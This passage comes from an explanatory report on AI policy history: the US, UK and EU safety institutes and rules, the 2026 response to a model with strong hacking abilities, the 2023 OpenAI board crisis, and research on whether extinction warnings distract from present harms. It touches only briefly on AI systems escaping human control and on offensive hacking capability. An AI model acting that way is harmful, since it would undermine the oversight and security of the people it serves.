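Critics of the network had also influenced the order, which built explicitly on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, a White House document on discrimination, privacy and other present harms. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote the *Blueprint*, had told Politico that effective altruists' warnings of catastrophe were "speculative science fiction". The two camps influenced different parts of the order. The safety camp got the requirement that bound private companies most directly,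 while many of the civil rights provisions were instructions to federal agencies.

### The disputes at NIST

The order gave much of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a science agency known for precise measurement. NIST housed a new US AI Safety Institute, which was to test advanced models. The institute had little money for this work. In March 2024, Schumer announced up to $10 million for it.

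In December 2023 six leaders of the House Science Committee, from both parties, wrote to NIST about its plans to fund outside research. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank*, another Politico report, describes how the dispute began. Three days after Biden signed the order, NIST staff told the committee that they intended to give grants to two outside groups, and there was no sign of an open competition. The staff did not mention the plan at a public session later that month or at a briefing for congressional staff in December. The lawmakers complained about this and about the quality of AI safety research. They wrote that researchers in the field often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims".

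Two unnamed people, an AI researcher and a policy specialist at a large technology company, told Politico that RAND was one of the intended recipients. The letter's text did not name RAND, but a footnote cited RAND's report on AI and biological weapons as an example of work that had not gone through academic peer review. NIST replied that it was considering a competitive process and had made no decisions.

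Unlike the complaint about donors, this objection would apply to poor evidence no matter who paid for it. It also appealed to people outside Congress. In February 2024 the research institute Data & Society cited the letter in its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order*, which advised NIST to build agreement on sound ways of testing AI that also protect people's rights.

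The next dispute concerned Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center. VentureBeat's *NIST staffers revolt against potential appointment of effective altruist AI researcher* claimed in March 2024 that employees and scientists were threatening to resign if he joined the institute, because they feared his links to effective altruism would compromise its objectivity. VentureBeat relied on at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation" and did not say whether they worked at NIST. The claim is hard to assess because no employee objected by name.

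Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists told VentureBeat on the record that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for the tasks the order set on chemical, biological and nuclear dangers. He also understood why scientists who were used to measuring well-defined things might be uneasy about testing for hypothetical ones.

Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, appointed Christiano head of AI safety that April. According to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, his job was to design and run tests of advanced models for abilities that threaten national security. His post was central, but he was one of seven leaders. Another was Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who has written critically about the power of wealthy philanthropists. Raimondo asked him to bring in the views of civil society.

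### Sunak's turn and the Bletchley summit

The British government changed course even faster. In March 2023 it published a policy paper that relied on existing regulators and proposed no new law. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei in Downing Street, and the statement afterwards listed "existential threats" among the risks they had discussed. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor whose investments included Anthropic, to run a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. Two months earlier Hogarth had published an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slowdown in the race to build "God-like AI".

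Politico claimed in an October 2023 investigation that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI. The makeup of the taskforce's first group of advisers only partly supports this. They included Christiano, but also Yoshua Bengio, as well as the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ and a leading doctor. Sunak also had his own reasons for wanting Britain to become the home of AI safety regulation, since the role would bring prestige and perhaps investment to a country with few large AI companies. The executives could meet him in person, so they did not need a network of fellows to reach him.

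In a speech on 26 October 2023, Sunak warned that in the most extreme and unlikely cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He also told people not to lose sleep over this and said Britain would not rush to regulate. He turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, the first government body of its kind, with far more money than its American counterpart would have. The institute depended on companies to provide their models voluntarily, and Sunak's government never introduced a bill to compel them.

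A few days later he hosted an international summit at Bletchley Park. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union. In it, they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not mention extinction, and they also covered bias, privacy and the protection of human rights. The participants commissioned a group led by Bengio to write a scientific review, which became the *International AI Safety Report*.

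More than 100 organisations and individuals had written to Sunak just before the summit to object. The Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say in how data is used, organised the letter, and Amnesty International was among the signatories. The signatories called the summit a missed opportunity because they thought it focused on remote dangers and gave large technology companies too much say. They also said it shut out the workers and communities AI was already affecting, for instance through automated decisions about hiring and dismissal. A few civil society researchers attended, including some from the Ada Lovelace Institute, but companies and governments had most of the seats.

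Sunak had chosen the subject of the summit, but he could not make other governments accept his priorities. The American vice-president, Kamala Harris, used her visit to argue that safety should cover threats to individuals, communities and institutions as well as to humanity as a whole. She described disinformation as one of the greatest threats to democracy.

### The EU's rules on systemic risk

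The European Union went further than either country by making its rules binding. Its AI Act, which came into force in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of Biden's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The term "systemic risk" covers much more than extinction, including large-scale harm to public health, security or fundamental rights.

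The rest of the Act deals mainly with present uses of AI in areas such as hiring, credit, policing and education. As early as 2021, the Future of Life Institute had urged lawmakers to include general-purpose models. Some governments were discussing the idea before ChatGPT appeared, but its release gave the proposal much more political weight. In late 2023, France, Germany and Italy still tried, unsuccessfully, to replace the binding rules for these models with self-regulation.

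### The reversal of 2025

President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order within hours of returning to office in January 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the new administration argued the order had placed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" on companies and threatened American leadership. Trump ordered a new plan for AI within 180 days, and the people he put in charge of it included the investor David Sacks, a critic of the safety movement. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent version of the reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it.

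The reversal also affected people who worked on present harms. Directives had required federal agencies to stop using AI tools unless they could show that the tools did not harm the public, and Trump told the White House to rewrite these directives. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, condemned the repeal in a statement from the Center for American Progress, which pointed out that Biden's order had also dealt with people's safety and rights.

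In February 2025, days after Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Ministers said it would concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both bodies dropped "safety" from their names but continued to test models for dangerous abilities. Much of what safety researchers had wanted from the institutes therefore survived, while the work Britain dropped was closer to AI ethics.

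### The response to Claude Mythos

In spring 2026 the Trump administration partly reversed its rejection of AI oversight. Anthropic had revealed Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking abilities. In early May CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release. Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) reported that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models not yet released. Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, said officials were considering an executive order setting out how such testing should work.

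The draft order that followed invited companies to give the government access to their models up to 90 days before wider release and ruled out any mandatory licence, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May but changed his mind. Kahn (2026) reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had played a key part in persuading him not to sign.

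Trump signed a revised version in early June. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, found that the order gives the government up to 30 days of access to a model before the developer shares it with other "trusted partners". The government and the developer choose those partners together, and the director of the National Security Agency makes the final decision on which models the arrangement covers. The order also set up a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, through which AI developers and operators of critical infrastructure can find and fix weaknesses in software.

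These events are a rough test of whether the network or the technology drove policy. The network's allies had lost much of their access to the White House in 2025, yet an administration openly hostile to them returned to testing within about 16 months. The Week's *AI: The White House's policy pivot* attributed the change chiefly to Mythos, which had alarmed national security officials, but also to other countries drafting their own rules and to Sacks losing his White House post in March. His departure makes the test less conclusive, because an influential opponent left at about the same time as the danger became visible. However, he and Zuckerberg were still able to delay the order in May, which suggests that events created enough pressure to overcome active opposition.

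The network also had links to these events. Moskovitz and Tallinn had been early investors in Anthropic, and CAISI was the former AI Safety Institute, where Christiano had been hired to design tests. Without CAISI, the administration would have had to build a testing body from nothing. Most plausibly, events determined when the government acted, while earlier work by people in the network made some responses easier than others.

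Mythos was also evidence for only part of the concern. Officials reacted to a model that could break into computers, a danger familiar to any intelligence agency, and the order dealt mainly with cybersecurity. The order did not commit the government to the view that AI might escape human control or cause extinction.

The response was also much weaker than the licensing that Alstott and Blumenthal had proposed in 2023. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, concluded in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that accelerationists still prevailed in the administration. It questioned why the order gave only a consulting role to agencies that have much of the government's cyber expertise, such as the Department of Homeland Security. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, doubted that agencies the administration had weakened could do the work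 the order gave them.

In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House and agreed to a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish it. Much of the industry therefore did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. People had argued about who drafted Biden's order, but its threshold was public.

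The secrecy drew objections from both the right and the left. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, which has received funding from Tallinn, filed freedom of information requests for the framework, and a group of Democratic senators demanded to see it. In *A secret AI framework won't work*, Hashim argued that publishing the framework would not be enough. He cited Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, who had written that secrecy will be the default as long as the White House holds the power to regulate AI. Hashim concluded that the only lasting solution is for Congress to take control of AI policy.

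## Did effective altruists bring about the firing of Sam Altman?

Two people from effective altruist circles sat on the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, when the board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, on Friday 17 November 2023. By the following Tuesday the board had agreed to take him back. Investors and commentators quickly blamed effective altruism for the dismissal, and one of OpenAI's lawyers later pursued the idea when she questioned a former director under oath.

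According to most of the testimony that has come out since then, the push to fire Altman came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who had been considering it for at least a year. The two directors with connections to effective altruism also voted to dismiss him, but their connections seem to have mattered more afterward, when the board discussed a merger with Anthropic.

### A charity in charge of a company

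OpenAI's founders set it up as a nonprofit in 2015. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, they did not want a single for-profit company to control a superintelligence, and they saw no realistic way to start a government project. They hoped to raise $1 billion. Within four years they learned that even this would not pay for training large models, so they created a subsidiary that could take investment. Microsoft had invested $13 billion by 2023.

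The nonprofit stayed in charge. OpenAI (2023) called it "the overall governing body for all OpenAI activities" when announcing Altman's dismissal. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most work at least as well as people, benefits all of humanity. The directors had to put that mission ahead of investors' returns, and a majority of them could dismiss the chief executive.

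The board had recently shrunk to six directors. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, left in March 2023. Shivon Zilis, an executive at one of Elon Musk's companies, and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, also left that year. Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023) described the connections between several of the remaining directors and effective altruism.

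| Director | Position | Ties to effective altruism | Part in the dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | None reported | Dismissed |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI | None reported | Removed from the board |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | No formal ties; broadly similar views on AI | Voted for it |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at CSET, the Georgetown think tank | Former employee of Open Philanthropy, which funded CSET; board member of the Centre for the Governance of AI | Voted for it |
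| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur and RAND scientist | Board member of Effective Ventures and the Centre for the Governance of AI | Voted for it |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Former colleague of Dustin Moskovitz at Facebook; board member of Moskovitz's company Asana | Voted for it |

Semafor said Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo had deep ties to the movement. This overstates D'Angelo's ties, which were business links to one of its donors. Semafor added that he had voiced similar worries about AI, but so had Altman, who signed the one-sentence extinction statement in May 2023. McCauley's ties were the closest, since Effective Ventures was central to the movement and William MacAskill had named her among its "senior figures". However, OpenAI had told a journalist in September 2023 that none of its directors were effective altruists.

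### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday the board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid" with it. The board made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as a director. Brockman quit the company the same day. By evening, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), three more people had left, including Jakub Pachocki, the director of research.

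On Saturday the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told employees that the firing had nothing to do with malfeasance, finances, safety or security. He called it "a breakdown in communication between Sam and the board". That day or the next, the directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders about a merger. Meanwhile, Altman's allies were negotiating his return.

On Sunday those negotiations failed, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming company Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it had hired Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI division. By Monday afternoon more than 95 percent of OpenAI's 700 or so employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless Altman and Brockman came back. Sutskever signed too, and apologised for his part in the dismissal.

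On Tuesday 21 November the board agreed to rehire both men. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, joined him.

The directors had explained so little that outsiders came up with their own explanations. Vinod Khosla, one of OpenAI's first investors, wrote that week that the directors had treated effective altruism as a religion and misapplied it. Semafor described Altman and Microsoft as outmanoeuvring "the effective altruists on the board". Others suspected that OpenAI had made a dangerous discovery, while Lightcap's message suggested a simpler dispute over honesty. Platformer thought the board had done its job badly but might have been right to worry about Altman. It also considered the view that a nonprofit could never have controlled a company worth up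 to $90 billion.

### The theory of a secret advance

Sutskever started the speculation about safety when he told employees that the board had acted "to make sure that OpenAI builds AGI that benefits all of humanity". Some of them concluded that the directors thought the company was moving too fast. Soon after Altman's return, Reuters reported that researchers had written to the board about a discovery called Q*, which they feared could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter, and a source told The Verge that the board had never received one. Reuters later linked Q* to the research behind o1, a model that OpenAI released to the public in 2024.

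Shear wrote that the board "did *not* remove Sam over any specific disagreement on safety". He had publicly favoured slowing AI development two months earlier, so he was unlikely to hide a dispute about safety. He also said he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired in December 2023, reached a similar conclusion after interviewing dozens of people and reviewing more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary that OpenAI released in March 2024, the firm found that the old board had acted because it had lost trust in Altman, not because of concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. The firm also concluded that the board had the authority to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

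OpenAI has never published the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors as investigation into his ouster* (2024) noted. The people who commissioned the review also had a stake in the outcome, because they had to decide whether to keep the chief executive whose return had brought them onto the board. Zilis complained at the 2026 trial that the firm had not told the public what really happened. She was biased too, as a close associate of Musk, who was suing OpenAI. But Toner, who had no reason to protect Altman, agreed with the review's main finding that the directors had stopped trusting him.

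However, some of the distrust was about safety. In the May 2024 interview transcribed in *Helen Toner, ex-OpenAI board member*, Toner said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Before the dismissal, Sutskever had claimed in writing that Altman misrepresented to Murati a company lawyer's view on whether a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, had to go before OpenAI's internal safety board. The directors do not seem to have thought that GPT-4 Turbo was about to cause a catastrophe, but if they could not rely on what Altman told them, they could not judge whether the next model was safe.

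### Why the directors stopped trusting Altman

Toner gave her first detailed public explanation in that 2024 interview. Fortune (2024) reported her claim that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and in some cases lied outright. She said the directors learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told them he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund while he presented himself as a director with no financial interest in OpenAI. Gizmodo quoted her as saying that Altman could find an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for any single case, but that all four directors who fired him eventually stopped believing him.

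Some of those explanations are plausible. OpenAI has said that it put the fund in Altman's name temporarily and that he did not benefit personally. It also presented ChatGPT as a research preview, and few people there expected it to become so popular. But Zilis, who was still on the board at the time and had no known ties to effective altruism, testified that the whole board had expressed "extreme concern" about the launch. This was the first worry about Altman that she raised internally. She also questioned a possible deal between OpenAI and Helion, a nuclear energy company in which Altman and Brockman had both invested.

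On 1 October 2025, Musk's lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath. He confirmed he had written a 52-page memo about Altman, which began by accusing him of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of undermining his executives and turning them against each other. Sutskever said the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, had asked him for supporting screenshots. He sent the memo only to them, by disappearing email, and wrote a similar one about Brockman. He testified that he had thought "termination" was the appropriate action against Altman.

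The memo is strong evidence of what Sutskever believed but weaker evidence of Altman's conduct. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. She was also Sutskever's only source for the claim that Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Murati had heard this from Lightcap, but Sutskever never checked it with Lightcap. Sutskever also did not speak to the company lawyer about GPT-4 Turbo, and admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

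Murati supplied some of that firsthand knowledge at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in spring 2026. She said in recorded testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", and that he had sometimes deceived her (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*, 2026). *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reported her view that he had undermined her in her job and that he still told people what they wanted to hear after he came back.

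In recorded testimony, McCauley described concerns about Altman's resistance to oversight, his lies, and complaints from senior staff. She said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). She thought others at OpenAI had begun to copy his dishonesty.

These accounts are not fully independent, since Sutskever relied on Murati and the other directors relied on both of them. Musk's lawyers also had a reason to present the testimony most damaging to Altman, because Musk owns a competing AI company. Even so, the witnesses describe the same behaviour, though they did not all agree that Altman should go. Murati wanted him back during the crisis but still testified that he had misled her.

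### Who began the move against him

Toner testified that the events leading to the dismissal began when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman. Consistent with this, Sutskever said in his deposition that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but had not thought it feasible while most directors were obviously friendly with Altman. That changed when directors left the board in 2023. According to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*, Sutskever confirmed at the trial that he had spent about a year thinking about the problem.

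Toner and McCauley could not have dismissed Altman on their own, because they had two of the six votes and needed both Sutskever and D'Angelo. Sutskever was not close to either woman and testified that he had spoken to them infrequently in 2023. He had also supported removing Toner from the board at one point. In October 2023 she had co-written a paper that compared Anthropic favourably with OpenAI, which Sutskever considered "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. It would be odd for him to join a plot led by someone he had recently wanted to remove.

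The paper gave Toner a possible personal motive, because Altman was looking for ways to get her off the board. It also led to another accusation that Altman had been dishonest. Field and Lopatto (2026) described evidence on the same Verge live blog that Altman had told Sutskever another director thought Toner should resign, and that this director denied saying so.

Effective altruism may still have contributed indirectly to the dismissal. Open Philanthropy got a seat on OpenAI's board when it gave OpenAI a grant, and Toner, a former Open Philanthropy employee, joined the board a few years later. If Altman's friends or investors had held her seat and McCauley's, Sutskever would probably not have had a majority for dismissing Altman. But a supervisory board needs directors who are independent of the chief executive, whatever connections brought them there.

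Supporters of the coup theory can point to a remark Toner made during the crisis. Sutskever testified that executives told the board OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would contradict its mission. Toner replied that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. OpenAI's 2018 charter put humanity's interests above the company's and promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious rival that came close to AGI first. Her reply would sound fanatical at an ordinary company, but a director of OpenAI with no interest in effective altruism could have accepted the principle behind it. The principle may not have applied in November 2023, however. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which he would agree with her, but that at that moment his answer was "definitely" no.

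### The call to Anthropic

The best evidence that effective altruists brought about the firing is that the board considered handing OpenAI to Anthropic. Former OpenAI employees had founded Anthropic, and Moskovitz and Tallinn had invested in it early. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, is the brother of its president, Daniela Amodei, who is married to Open Philanthropy co-founder Holden Karnofsky. At Sutskever's deposition, one of OpenAI's lawyers asked him about Toner's old job at Open Philanthropy and then about most of these links.

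Sutskever testified that on a call that weekend, most likely on Saturday 18 November, Toner told the other directors about a proposed merger with Anthropic, which would have taken over the leadership of OpenAI. He did not know whether Toner had approached Anthropic or the reverse. The directors then held a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic. He said the Anthropic side was excited but raised practical obstacles, which he could not remember, and the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, but he was not sure whether anyone had argued for it.

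In a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*, Toner denied having made the call happen and disagreed that any of the directors had supported a merger. The article also stated that Sutskever had identified her as the one who suggested it, which goes further than his testimony. Reuters gave a different account in November 2023. Citing people briefed on the matter, it reported that the board had approached Dario Amodei about replacing Altman and possibly merging the companies, and that he had declined both offers.

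According to Field and Lopatto, Toner's testimony at the trial confirmed that the directors had discussed a merger and making Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. Toner had thought this "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". This is compatible with her earlier denial, since she could have considered the option without supporting it, but it shows that she took the idea seriously.

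None of these accounts comes from a neutral witness. Toner had her reputation to defend. Sutskever still owned a stake in OpenAI, thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, and had an old grievance against Dario Amodei. In his memo, he had criticised Altman for not rejecting demands Amodei had made years earlier to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Nobody has published messages or call records that would show who approached whom first.

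The timing of the merger discussion matters more than who initiated it. Every account places it after the dismissal, when the board was short of options and OpenAI's executives were demanding Altman's return. If the directors had dismissed him in order to merge with Anthropic, they would presumably have found out beforehand whether Anthropic was willing and able to merge. Instead they appointed Murati interim chief executive, and she soon wanted Altman back. They also reportedly offered the job to people outside effective altruism, including Nat Friedman, the former head of the software company GitHub. Dario Amodei had led research at OpenAI, and that record alone made him an obvious candidate.

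The call does show that some directors were willing to consider giving a close competitor control of OpenAI, which few corporate boards would do. Shared views about safety, and probably personal connections, made Anthropic acceptable to them. Messages between directors and Anthropic from before 17 November would make the coup theory much stronger, but none has come to light. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether Anthropic had contacted any director that month, he said he had heard only speculation.

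### A rushed dismissal

People on every side of the dispute agree that the board handled the dismissal badly. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted quickly, had not warned the people most affected and had not carried out a full inquiry. Altman got no chance to answer the accusations. Toner confirmed at the trial that the directors also had not heard Brockman's side, looked at the two men's personnel files or consulted Microsoft. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. Murati said the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted".

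Sutskever did not send Altman the memo because he believed that if Altman learned of the directors' discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". A board that suspects its chief executive of manipulating people can't easily investigate him while he still runs the company. But the board could have hired outside lawyers to question Murati and the other executives named in the memo, or suspended Altman while they did so. Sutskever said it had not occurred to him to speak to the people he named.

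The directors also no longer needed surprise after Friday afternoon, and could then have given employees examples of what they meant by a lack of candour. They gave none, and Altman and his allies supplied their own account. McCauley testified that the directors heard Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Sutskever had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about the dismissal.

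Semafor linked these mistakes to the movement, arguing that effective altruists were detached from practical expertise and seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". This is a fair criticism of Toner and McCauley as directors, but it is less convincing as an explanation of the mistakes, because D'Angelo made the same ones after running a technology company for more than a decade.

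### Why the board had to give in

The directors had full formal authority over OpenAI, but they depended on people who could leave and on money that others controlled. A former employee described the company to Platformer as "a money incinerator". It used Microsoft's computers and needed new investment to keep operating. Many employees owned stakes in the company and were waiting for a planned sale of shares. Those stakes would have been worth little if OpenAI had collapsed.

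Microsoft made the threat to leave credible by offering jobs to OpenAI's employees. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he became very concerned when he heard people at OpenAI talking about starting a new company. He wanted Microsoft to "hang onto the band that created all this technology". During the crisis he reassured customers that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", meaning that it supplied OpenAI's computing power and sold products built on its models. Zilis called that remark "terrifying" because she thought it meant Microsoft had complete control.

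The power of capital therefore explains Altman's return better than any other reading, but it does not explain his dismissal, the loyalty many employees felt to him, or their anger at directors who would not explain themselves. Murati shared some of the directors' complaints and had supplied much of their evidence, but by the weekend she thought OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and supported Altman's return. Toner testified that Murati had been waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind", according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. If Murati had publicly backed the board, more employees might have hesitated to sign the letter.

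### What the jury decided

The trial did not settle whether the board was right to fire Altman. Musk, who had given OpenAI $38 million in its early years, argued that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust by turning the organisation into a business and enriching themselves. He asked the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and award $150 billion to a charitable trust, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). The firing came up because a magistrate judge had ruled it relevant to these claims.

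On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, agreed with it and dismissed the case. Michigan Public (2026) noted that the jury had sidestepped the central accusation, that Altman and Brockman had abandoned OpenAI's founding mission and profited from doing so. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jurors also did not decide whether Microsoft had helped the two men, or whether Musk had acted improperly by trying to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival business.

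The verdict therefore doesn't show that the directors were wrong about Altman or that a court accepted the testimony against him. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told the Daily Journal that he planned to appeal (*Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission*).

### Effective altruism and nonprofit oversight after the crisis

The crisis hurt effective altruism whether or not the movement had caused it. Semafor called it the movement's second major crisis in a year, after the collapse of FTX. Platformer, which had some sympathy for the board's worries, wrote that the episode had made people in AI safety look like "laughingstocks". The directors' silence made the damage worse. Toner did not describe their reasons in detail until six months later, when the story of an ideological coup was already well established.

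The dismissal also weakened confidence in nonprofit control. Earlier in November 2023, Microsoft's president had argued that OpenAI's nonprofit status made it more trustworthy than Meta. Within days of the dismissal, Tallinn told Semafor that the crisis showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes", and that the world should not rely on them. Tallinn was one of Anthropic's first investors, and Anthropic also relies on a governance scheme, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, to keep commercial pressure in check.

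In March 2024, OpenAI's new board tightened the company's rules on conflicts of interest and set up an anonymous hotline for whistleblowers. It also added three directors with experience of running or advising large organisations, and returned Altman to the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried because the departing directors' replacements lacked their safety experience. OpenAI later dissolved her team, which studied how to prepare for AGI, and another that worked on keeping advanced AI under human control.

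In 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a type of company that must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns about a quarter of it, a stake that OpenAI's lawyers valued at $200 billion during the trial. The foundation still appoints the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change only after OpenAI accepted conditions, including one that lets the nonprofit's safety committee stop the release of a model. On paper, the committee's power resembles the old board's, but state officials can now sue OpenAI if it breaks the agreement.

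## Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some of the first critics of the March 2023 pause letter also wanted governments to regulate AI companies. The letter had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper about the risks of large language models. Three days later its writers replied in a statement from DAIR (2023), the research institute that one of them, Timnit Gebru, had founded. They objected that the letter steered the debate towards imaginary "powerful digital minds" and away from harms that companies were already causing. Their examples were exploiting workers, stealing data to train models, spreading synthetic media and concentrating power in a few hands. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for what their products generate. They also wanted the people most affected by AI, including artists, gig workers and traumatised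 content moderators, to have a say.

The authors claimed that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. This was an overstatement, because the letter did raise propaganda and job losses, though not the labour and data behind the systems. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author, said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

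This worry predates ChatGPT. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) said that superintelligence is easy to talk about because Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark tell wonderful stories about it, but that it is not necessarily the greatest risk.

Organisations that campaign on present harms have since extended the criticism to governments and donors. In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued that fears of extinction had "often eclipsed the long list of material harms" in policy fights and had drawn attention away from passing new laws and enforcing existing ones. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that AI poses long-term risks but argue that people who treat speculative disasters as calculable redirect attention and resources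 from concrete harms.

These critics claim that warnings of extinction divert public attention, money, lawmakers' time and researchers' careers from present harms. Any of the four claims could be true without the others. An experiment can test whether people who read about extinction worry less about discrimination. Testing the claim about money requires grant records, the claim about lawmakers requires bills and agendas, and the claim about careers requires evidence of what students and researchers would otherwise have worked on. Each claim requires evidence that present harms get less than they would have otherwise, not just that extinction gets a lot of attention.

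### Three experiments on readers

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the claim about public attention most directly in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, none of whom took part in more than one. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

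Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductory texts. One group read about existential risks, another about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, and the third about AI's benefits. A fourth group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the headlines would differ in topic but not in tone.

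Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, Hoes and Gilardi asked how capable AI was of causing each outcome. They later suspected that this question mixed up how likely people thought an outcome was with how much it would matter, so in the second experiment they asked separately how likely it was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The third experiment included all three questions. The table gives the effect of the existential-risk headlines on the ratings. The adjusted p-value is the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, corrected for the number of tests.

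| Participants' rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate risks | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
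| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
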